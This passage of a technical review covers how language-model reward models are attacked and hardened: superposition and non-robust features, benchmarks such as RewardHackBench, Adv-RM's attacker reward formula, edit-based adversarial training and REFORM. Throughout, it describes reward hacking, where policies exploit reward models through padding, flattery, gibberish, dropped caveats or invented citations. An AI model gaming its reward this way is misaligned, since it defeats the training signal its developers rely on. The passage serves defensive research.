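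Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreeing that such bugs exist. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs would not remove the examples that do. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer, which their explanation of transfer predicts.

The exchange suggests testing an exploit on a second reward model trained on the same preferences. If the exploit works on both models, its cause is probably in the data, and retraining on the same data is unlikely to remove it. If it works on only one, it is more likely an accident of that training run.

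More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with n dimensions can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature therefore weakly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small, but an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up.

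Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly. They estimated that adversarial images made with projected gradient descent (PGD) activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. They couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't tell how much of its vulnerability superposition explains.

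*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, though not that it is necessary. When a small classifier had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD found almost exactly the changes predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between two such networks only if the networks arranged their features similarly, which depended on correlations in the training data. The transfer rate was 5% with uncorrelated inputs and 98% with strongly correlated ones. The features an attacker activates may have nothing to do with the label, so transfer is weaker evidence of a useful feature than Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests.

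Many reward models compute the score as w · h, where h is the network's final hidden state and w is a fixed vector called the reward head. Every feature whose direction overlaps with w therefore affects the score. In 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two unrelated directions of length 1 averages about 0.0125, ignoring sign. Suppose an ordinary text activates 100 unrelated features with strength 1. Their overlaps with w have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they shift the score by about 0.16. A text that activates 1,000 such features, all with positive overlaps, shifts it by about 12.5. Real networks rescale their activations, which would shrink this number, but an optimizer could still add up many tiny contributions, as in Goodfellow's linear classifier.

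### Why robustness can cost accuracy

If classifiers rely on non-robust features because those features are useful, giving them up should reduce accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y with 95% probability. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With η = 3/√d and a large d, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on it.

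An attacker who may change every feature by 2η can shift the weak features from ηy to −ηy. A classifier that averages them is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

No classifier can have both 99.9% ordinary accuracy and robustness to the attack. In 95% of attacked examples, the strong feature points to the true class and the weak ones point to the other. These examples look exactly like ordinary examples of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong, which make up 5% of ordinary data. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so classifying one correctly means misclassifying the other, and each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it gives up can add at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% under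 attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%, however much training data it has.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be less severe on real data. Ilyas and colleagues described a similar task on which adversarial training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In Tsipras's image experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it once there were enough data.

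### Do exploits use cues that predict preference?

In images, a feature is "non-robust" if a tiny change to the image can reverse it. For a reward model, a better definition is a feature that predicts which response people prefer but that a policy can add without improving the response. Length and formatting fit this definition even though anyone can see them. The first prediction is that most exploits use cues like these. A developer can look for candidates by counting how often the preferred response in the training data is longer, has more headings, or sounds more confident.

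Even a weak cue can become a strong exploit. Suppose that, among responses with equally good content, one that is 100 words longer wins 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If the reward model extrapolates this pattern linearly, a policy that adds 500 words gains about 2 points, as much as it would gain from an improvement in content that wins 88% of comparisons.

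Reward models do show such biases. Stiennon's summarization model undervalued edits that made a summary both shorter and better. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists length bias and agreeing with users who are wrong among the known forms of reward hacking. To find the responsible features after RL, its method compares responses from before and after training, reconstructs a reward function that would explain the difference, and splits that function's score into contributions from separate features. It flags a feature as suspect if the feature's contribution to the score of known exploits is more than two standard deviations above normal. The method separated exploits from other responses much better than a cutoff on the reward score did. The paper tested the method on three problems, including excessive refusal, which also fits the prediction because refusing is often the preferred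 response to a harmful request.

The clearest evidence on style comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In its hard set, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on this set. On chat questions, the models chose the right answer 30% of the time on average, compared with the about 50% expected from guessing, presumably because they rewarded the style.

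Liu and colleagues also built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of a good and a flawed response. For 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The eight models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the benchmark's test pairs. One flaw, the removal of appropriate caveats, succeeded in 23% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, which suggests that reward models learn confidence as a cue in addition to length and formatting.

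HARVE is a method for removing such cues without retraining. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of flaw on which it did worst and found the training pairs in which it preferred the flawed response. They averaged the difference in hidden state h between the flawed and the good responses, which gives one "hacking direction" per kind of flaw. The edit then changes only the reward head:

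w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the span of the hacking directions. With α = 1, changes along these directions no longer affect the score. There were about 20 training pairs for each kind of flaw, and the edit needs only the pairs that fooled the model.

Editing raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response by an average of 24 percentage points on the targeted flaws, according to the per-model results (the paper's text gives 21.1). Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised it by about 7 points. But the best values of α were between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited models penalize what they used to reward. A policy could then exploit the reward model in the opposite direction, for example by adding needless caveats.

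Liu and colleagues also checked whether the hacking directions were just a general style direction, which they estimated by comparing long and short good responses. The overlap was moderate, with an average cosine of 0.40. Removing only the style direction lowered the results on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the rest of each hacking direction raised them by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised them by 16.7. They concluded that exploits depend on several features acting together. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which records only which response wins, so two edits that each close half of a score gap would have little effect separately but a large effect when combined.

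Gibberish exploits fit the first prediction poorly. The strings that outscored GPT-5 in Zhang's attack contain no visible cue that people prefer, and preference data are unlikely to include anything like them. They could be bugs in Nakkiran's sense, or they could activate many overlapping features at once. A researcher could adapt the experiment with mislabeled images by training a new reward model on pairs in which gibberish beats good answers, then testing it on ordinary pairs. If the model predicted human preferences better than chance, the gibberish would contain useful features.

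### Do similar reward models share exploits?

The second prediction is that reward models trained on similar data have similar flaws. If so, a tester could find exploits in an open model and try them on a private one, and the models in an ensemble trained on the same data would share many errors.

Liu and colleagues' results for the 13 kinds of flaw allow a rough comparison, though they didn't test transfer. The table gives the average gap between two models in how often they preferred the good response.

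| Reward models | What they have in common | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B and FsfairX 8B | Overlapping developers | 5 points |
| FsfairX 8B and Skywork-Reward 8B | Closely related Llama base models | 15 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B and 20B | Same reward model family | 14 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 0.6B and 3B | Same reward model family | 16 points |

RM-Mistral and FsfairX have very similar weaknesses despite their different base models. Shared training data could explain this, but so could other choices by the same developers. Within each of the two families, models of different sizes differ a lot, which counts against a simple version of the prediction, though the gap is partly due to the larger model being better overall. The comparison also can't show whether two models fail on the same responses, which transfer requires. This evidence therefore doesn't establish whether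 an exploit found on a small reward model will work on a larger one from the same family.

### Does removing the cues cost accuracy?

The third prediction is that a reward model without these cues will be somewhat less accurate on ordinary comparisons. The drop may be small. For example, a reward model might predict 70% of preferences from content alone and 60% from length alone. If the two signals are independent and Gaussian, using both gives 72%, so removing length lowers accuracy by 2 points. A drop of that size would not justify rejecting a hardened reward model.

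Removing a cue such as length or style should lower a reward model's accuracy only on data where the cue still predicts the label. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly argues that discouraging shortcuts often lowers accuracy on data like the training set, but that features that cause the label stay predictive when conditions change. Removing the cue should therefore raise accuracy on a benchmark that makes length or style misleading.

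HARVE's results are consistent with that, but they don't test the trade-off itself. Accuracy on the hard set of RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight models. The results for each model give an average gain of 5.3 points, although the paper's text gives 2.4, and RM-Mistral alone gained almost 21. Liu and colleagues had also considered RM-Bench when choosing α, so it wasn't an independent test. On the RewardHackBench flaws that the edit didn't target, three models got worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the text describes an improvement for all eight. Some losses were larger. For example, GRM's accuracy on hard math questions fell from 36% to 29%.

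In both benchmarks, the flawed response in each pair is misleading in some way. Measuring the predicted loss of accuracy would require ordinary comparisons that resemble the training data. Beigi and colleagues reported that their repairs kept capabilities within 3% of the original model's, but that figure describes the repaired policy, not a reward model's accuracy.

### Better outputs from the same pressure

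The work on non-robust features also supports a more hopeful prediction. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained classifier to generate images, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurry ones. They did all of this by changing the pixels to raise the classifier's score for a class, and the results were recognizable images. Doing the same with an ordinary classifier produces imperceptible, meaningless changes, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes.

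Tsipras's example suggests why. The easiest way to raise the ordinary classifier's score is to shift thousands of weak features slightly, which leaves the image looking the same. A robust classifier ignores those features, so raising its score requires changing the strong feature. Generating an image also takes much larger changes than the attacks used in adversarial training, so the benefit extends beyond the norm ball. This matters for RL because a policy doesn't stay inside a norm ball.

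If the same holds for reward models, a policy trained against a hardened one should write better responses at the same KL divergence. The analogy is imperfect because a picture of a dog only has to look like a dog, while a response can have every visible sign of quality and still be false. A direct test would be to run RL against the original and the hardened reward model with the same KL limit and ask people to compare the responses. Liu and colleagues didn't use their edited reward models in RL, so it isn't known whether HARVE would lead to better responses.

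## Choosing the adversarial examples to train on

Once developers have guessed where a reward model's errors lie, they can train it on examples of those errors. Research on classifiers predicts that the choice of examples matters a great deal, because adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. With reward models, unlike image classifiers, someone or something must also judge whether each new response is actually bad.

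### Robustness to one kind of attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against several attacks. An "all pixels" attack can change every pixel value by up to 4/255. A "few pixels" attack can make large changes in a few places, as long as the changes across the whole image total no more than 2000/255 (about 7.8). A "rotation" attack turns the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, with a dash where the paper reported no result.

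| Trained against | Unaltered images | All pixels | Few pixels | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| All pixels | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Few pixels | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotation | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |
| All pixels and few pixels | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |
| All pixels and rotation | 93.1% | 69.6% | – | 75.2% |

Training against changes to all pixels gave almost no protection from rotation, and training against rotation gave no protection from changes to all pixels. However, training against changes to a few pixels gave some protection from changes to all pixels.

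Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable, using the example from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and d weak ones. Suppose d is 10,000 and each weak feature leans toward the correct label by only 0.03. An attacker who may move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An attacker whose changes may total at most 2 across all features can flip the strong feature, but spreading those changes over the weak features would shift their average by only 0.0002. A classifier that resists one attacker therefore has to rely on features that the other can reverse. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier does better than 50% accuracy, which is what always guessing the same label achieves.

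Similarly, a reward model trained to ignore polished formatting may rely more on citations, which a policy can invent.

The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. For each image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one adversarial example of every kind and trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. The second approach, shown in the last two rows of the table, gave far better overall protection than training on a single attack, but the classifier was a little less robust to each attack than one trained on that attack alone. The compute needed to generate examples also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

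Training against each attack separately doesn't fully protect against combinations of them. A classifier trained on both changes to all pixels and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one for each image, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of the two. An RL policy can also combine exploits freely, for instance by using both padding and flattery in the same answer.

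Adversarial training can also fail because of how the examples are generated. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier against three norm-bounded, gradient-based attacks, and it seemed to resist all three. Attacks that don't use gradients then cut its accuracy to about 52%. Part of the cause was gradient masking. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so small changes didn't affect its output and an attacker couldn't tell from the gradient that a larger change would work. Adversarial training could also mask a reward model's gradients, which wouldn't protect it against an RL policy.

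In malware detection, as with images, training against one attack can fail to protect against another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that rewrites a program while preserving its structure. Training on the rewritten programs gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD examples did not consistently help against rewriting.

### Where the labels come from

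Before training on an exploit, a developer has to know that it is worse than some other response to the same prompt. Human judges can decide this, but many of the candidates from ordinary RL turn out not to be exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues over-optimized policies against three public reward models, human judges confirmed a reward model error in only 18% to 24% of the pairs they saw. At that rate, a developer needs four to six judgments to find each exploit.

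A developer can avoid most of this cost by assuming the label. They can trust a second reward model, make edits that are very unlikely to improve a response, or take responses from a policy trained to write bad ones.

If the assumption is wrong, the reward model learns to penalize good responses, and the usual training loss magnifies the mistake. For a pair whose preferred response scores d points above the rejected one, the loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of size σ(−d). This is 0.12 for an ordinary pair that the model ranks in line with its label by 2 points, and 0.88, about seven times as large, for a pair that it ranks against its label by 2 points. Adversarial pairs are, by design, ones that the model ranks against their labels, so a few hundred bad labels among them can do more damage than the same number among ordinary pairs.

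### Adv-RM: a policy trained to attack

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses RL to train an attacker against a target reward model, R₁, and labels the attacker's responses using a second reward model, R₂. R₂ can be a copy of R₁ trained on the same preference data in a different order. Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. A response that gets a high score from R₁ and a very low one from R₂ is therefore likely to be unusual, and Bukharin and colleagues assume that it is also bad.

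Both models' scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and receives this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

Here T(x) is the average R₁ score of the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. They list C as −25, but the formula makes sense only if it subtracts 25.

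Suppose λ is 10, the threshold T(x) is 0.2, and the attacker writes an answer without punctuation. R₁ scores it 1.5 and R₂ scores it −2.0. The R₁ score is above the threshold, so the attacker's reward is 1.5 − 10 × (−2.0) = 21.5.

Changing the numbers shows why each part of the formula is there. A good answer that scores 1.5 under R₁ and 1.4 under R₂ earns 1.5 − 14 = −12.5, so the attacker learns to avoid it. A terrible answer that scores −0.5 and −3.0 misses the threshold and earns −25.5. Without the threshold it would earn 29.5, more than the real exploit, and the attacker would learn to write text that both reward models already score low. If λ were 1, an excellent answer scoring 5 and 1 would earn 4, more than the 3.5 for the answer without punctuation.

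The experiments support this reasoning. In a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if R₁ scored the response above the reference policy's average and the gold reward fell more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. Full Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

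After training the attacker, Adv-RM keeps only responses that clear the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. Skipping this filter lowered the strict success rate to 73.3%. With λ at 10, the filter depends almost entirely on R₂, so R₂ in effect labels the adversarial examples. If the two models' standardized scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses, R₁ − 10R₂ has a standard deviation of about 9.2. A response with an R₁ score of 1.5 then passes only if its R₂ score is at least about 1.7 standard deviations below average.

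Each surviving response becomes the rejected response in a training pair. The preferred response comes from the reference policy, and R₁ scores it above that policy's average but below the rejected response. Nobody checks that the preferred response is better. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it in another round.

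Comparing disagreement with the gold reward tests the assumption behind the labels. The correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but −0.05 among ordinary responses from the reference policy, where disagreement barely predicted quality. Disagreement is therefore useful for labeling extreme cases, but subtracting it from the reward during RL would mostly add noise.

### How well the attack works

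Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one response in a pair and the judge preferred the other. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, without knowing where the responses came from. Two language models judged responses to 128 prompts and had to give the same answer whichever response came first. TextFooler, an older attack, replaces words with synonyms.

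| Target and attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B, over-optimized policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, over-optimized policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B, TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
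| Nemotron 340B, over-optimized policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human results also roughly indicate how reliable Adv-RM's labels are. If people agree that 79% of the attacks are worse than the alternative, a developer who labels them all as worse is right at least 79% of the time. The remaining 21% could include ties, but that is still enough possible errors to justify checking a sample by hand.

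The choice of judge also affects which examples a developer keeps. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A developer who used Llama 405B to verify the labels would have thrown away most of the valid examples. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool the judges. The judge and the target are both Llama models, which might make shared errors more likely.

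Each target had its own weakness. Skywork rewarded answers that simply repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded missing punctuation. Attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them. The method explains part of this lack of transfer. The attack on Nemotron 340B used Llama-Nemotron 70B as R₂, so the attacker was rewarded for finding text that Llama-Nemotron 70B scored low. The attack on Llama-Nemotron used a different model as R₂, so its failure to transfer to Nemotron 340B is better evidence that the two models have different weaknesses.

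Subtracting R₂ also limits which exploits Adv-RM can find. Two reward models trained on the same preferences will probably both overrate long or confident answers. If both give a padded answer a score of 2, the attacker earns 2 − 20 = −18 and learns not to pad. The search therefore favors errors specific to one model, like Nakkiran's bugs, over exploits learned from patterns in the data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a response that every reward model overrates.

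This may partly explain why an over-optimized policy met the success criterion in only about 8% of cases, compared with 99% for Adv-RM. The over-optimized policy's responses were mostly good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model that has learned to reject missing punctuation may still reward excessive formatting.

### What Adv-RM's examples do for RL

Training on these examples helped anyway, mainly by extending how long policies could be trained safely, though the best result changed little. In the synthetic setting, policies trained against an Adv-RM reward model reached a slightly higher peak gold reward than policies trained against an ordinary one, and lost much less of it afterward. With real preference data and language models as judges, the Adv-RM policies kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps.

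A simpler method called RRM came fairly close. It adds pairs in which one response answers a different prompt, so the label is obvious. Bukharin and colleagues also tried these pairs as an attack, but the pairs never fooled the reward model. Training on examples can therefore help in RL even if the reward model already handles them correctly, and a developer who keeps only successful attacks may discard useful data.

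Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Scores rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat comparisons and fell by 1.1 points on easy ones. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so it was not a fully independent test, but the results show no sign of a large loss in accuracy.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute needed to train a reward model and a policy. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, and training a policy against it took 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM trains one attacker and one new reward model, which adds another 224 GPU-hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

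### Edits that should never raise the score

Damaging existing responses in ways that need no judge takes fewer resources. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compared five such methods on reward models and on two kinds of search model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters.

- Rudimentary training inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words.
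- HotFlip training replaces a token with one that the gradient predicts will raise the score.
- Injection training inserts an unrelated sentence.
- PGD training moves the vectors that represent the tokens by a small distance, in the direction that increases the loss.
- Paraphrase training has a language model reword the response and penalizes any difference between the two scores.

The first three share a simple rule: the edited response y′ should not outscore the original y. The training loss gains a penalty

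w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where w sets its strength. If an inserted advertisement raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.6 and w is 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. If the advertisement lowers the score, there is no penalty. This is the closest thing text has to the label rule for images. It covers a narrower range of changes and guards only against overestimates, but those are the errors that matter in RL.

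Tamber and colleagues trained models with each method at several strengths and attacked them. Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. One makes rudimentary edits, another makes HotFlip swaps, and the third swaps in words that a masked language model suggests to fit the context. The injection attack adds a sentence to a preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The table gives the rank correlation between training strength and robustness for the reward model, with signs set so that positive means stronger training helped.

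| Attack | Rudimentary training | HotFlip training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| HotFlip swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Robustness transfers well between attacks that change existing words, but much less from those attacks to ones that insert sentences. Tramèr and Boneh's result therefore holds here in a weaker form, because robustness transfers mainly within a family of similar attacks. Training with PGD, the method taken most directly from image work, helped only modestly against word changes and not at all against inserted sentences. Training on paraphrases had almost no effect.

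HotFlip training also passes a basic check for gradient masking. It uses gradients to generate its examples, but at medium strength it lowered the success rate of rudimentary edits, which don't use gradients, from 93.3% to 73.7%. If training had only masked the model's gradients, these edits should have worked as well as before.

### Combining the edits

Tamber and colleagues then combined all the methods except paraphrasing. They applied PGD to every token and chose one of the other three edits at random for each response. Sampling reduces the compute needed, and it has a precedent in work on images. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes that training must cover every attack in the threat model over time, but not all at once.

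The next table gives the success rate of each attack at medium training strength, with the average number of edit steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
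| Sentence injection | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combination beat each method used alone at the same strength on the first two attacks and matched injection training on the last. But strength mattered as much as variety. HotFlip training alone, at its highest strength, reduced attack success to 30.3% for rudimentary edits, 42.0% for HotFlip swaps and 89.7% for masked-language-model swaps. All three rates were lower than the medium-strength combination's, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons was nearly the same. The combination kept a clear lead only on injection.

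The poor result on masked-language-model swaps may be less bad than it looks, because the success criterion assumes that an edited version of a bad response is still bad. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected response complied with a harmful request. After 195 swaps, the text warned that the requested content was illegal, so part of its higher score may have been deserved. Assuming that edits don't improve a response is safe for one random edit, but becomes less reliable as an optimizer makes hundreds of them.

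More ordinary data can also make a reward model harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, no adversarial examples. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, rudimentary edits succeeded 57.3% of the time and HotFlip swaps 68.3% of the time, close to the rates for combined training. But against the 8-billion-parameter version, the same attacks succeeded 84.0% and 88.0% of the time, so neither more data nor a larger model reliably replaces adversarial training.

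### Accuracy and RL after training on edits

Tamber and colleagues' results also help test the prediction that accuracy on ordinary comparisons will fall. They evaluated their reward models on two benchmarks, one made of human preferences, and on held-out pairs from the training data.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no adversarial training | 63.3% | 0.184 |
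| 3B, combined, medium strength | 62.9% | 0.177 |
| 3B, combined, high strength | 62.9% | 0.182 |
| 8B, no adversarial training | 66.9% | 0.157 |
| 8B, combined, medium strength | 67.8% | 0.154 |
| 8B, combined, high strength | 67.1% | 0.158 |

The predicted drop in performance on held-out pairs hardly appears. Medium-strength training even lowered the loss on them, much as adversarial training improved Tsipras's image classifiers when data were scarce. But typing errors and stray sentences don't predict which response people prefer, so a model can ignore them without becoming less accurate. The result doesn't show what happens when a developer removes a cue that does predict preferences, such as length.

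Tamber and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the policy trained against the medium-strength model won 46.3% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 42.6%. With a penalty of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The high-strength model gave similar results. These gains are small, but the policies trained against the robust models achieved them with a lower KL divergence from the reference policy. This fits the earlier prediction that a more robust reward model should produce better outputs under the same optimization pressure.

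Better accuracy on ordinary pairs can't fully explain the gain, because the high-strength model had a slightly higher held-out loss than the ordinary one and still produced a better policy. Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as reduced reward hacking. That is plausible, but the policy trained with the ordinary reward model also beat the initial policy, winning 55.5% of comparisons at the lower penalty. The experiment compares finished policies, so it doesn't show that the ordinary policy's quality had started to fall during training.

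Training on typing errors helps, which is somewhat surprising because a fluent policy rarely makes them. Perhaps the penalties make the reward model less sensitive to irrelevant details in general, including some that a fluent policy can change. The method also takes fairly little compute. Training the 3-billion-parameter reward model with all four kinds of example took about 36 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. That isn't directly comparable to Adv-RM's extra 448 hours, because the models and hardware differ, but unlike Adv-RM, this method doesn't require training an attacker.

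### REFORM: labels from the policy that wrote the text

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, get their labels from the source of the text. Their method, REFORM, first trains a misaligned policy on a preference dataset with every preference reversed. Whatever this policy writes should be bad. REFORM then uses the reward model to steer the policy toward bad responses that score well. At each position it takes the five tokens that the misaligned policy π⁻ considers most likely, and picks the token v that maximizes

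r(x, y so far, v) + α log π⁻(v | x, y so far)

The first term is the reward model's score for the partial response, and the second keeps the text fluent. REFORM also runs the search in reverse, steering a well-behaved policy toward good responses that get low scores. This search doesn't require training a separate attacker with RL, but a reward model's score for a partial response only roughly predicts its score for the full response.

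Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested such pairs have the most influence on training. They kept a new response only if it reversed the reward model's ranking of the pair. Then they trained a new model on the original and added pairs. The new 7-billion-parameter models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalizing harmful words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, the standard error is about 2 points, so these drops could be chance.

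Retraining from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang only fine-tuned the reward model on the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a term that kept its internal representations close to the original ones raised this to only 52.3%. Training only on corrections can apparently erase what a reward model has learned about ordinary responses.

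REFORM beat simpler searches mainly at finding good responses that score too low. Random edits and prompting a language model for specific changes were about as effective as REFORM at finding bad responses that score too high, which are the more dangerous error for RL. Policies trained with REFORM's reward models were slightly less harmful than those trained with the originals, but the experiments didn't test whether RL could run longer before quality fell.

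The search found more overrated responses when it could choose among ten or more tokens, but those responses were less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text. A developer worried that the reward model overrates gibberish might set a higher limit.

### Choosing a mix

None of these experiments tested every source of examples together, but they suggest a reasonable procedure that starts with the exploits the next policy is most likely to find.

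1. Run ordinary RL against the current reward model, and have people compare its highest-scoring responses with those of the reference policy. Transfer between families of attacks is poor, so examples from other sources may not cover what a real policy does. Expect to pay for several judgments per exploit.
2. For each cue that the training data might reward by mistake, have a language model add one flaw to a good answer. Liu and colleagues' categories are a useful checklist: invented authority, broken reasoning, agreeing too readily with the user, answering a different question, and polished writing that hides errors. Character edits don't produce these exploits, and Adv-RM tends to miss them when both of its reward models have the same bias. Add pairs with the opposite flaw, such as needless caveats, so that the reward model doesn't simply reverse its preference.
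3. Train an attacker with Adv-RM to look for exploits that nobody has thought of. Choose a second reward model with different training data if possible, because it is less likely to share the target's biases. Have people check a sample of about a hundred pairs, and tighten the filter if many of the labels are wrong.
4. Apply one random edit or inserted sentence to each training response, with a penalty if the score rises. This needs no labels and had little effect on accuracy. Use both edits and insertions, because robustness to one carries over only weakly to the other, and leave out paraphrasing.
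5. Put several exploits into some of the examples, such as padding together with an invented citation. Classifiers trained on each attack separately were weaker against mixtures, and a policy has no reason to use only one exploit at a time.
6. Keep one family of exploits out of training for later testing, then retrain from scratch on the original preferences and the new examples together. Fine-tuning on the new examples alone could destroy the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses.

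## How much adversarial training to do and when to stop

After choosing a mix of examples, a developer must decide how many to use, how long to train on them, and how many rounds of attack and retraining to run. Work on image classifiers predicts that too much adversarial training can reduce robustness, and that a small amount can be worse than none because robustness needs more data than accuracy does.

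### Robust overfitting

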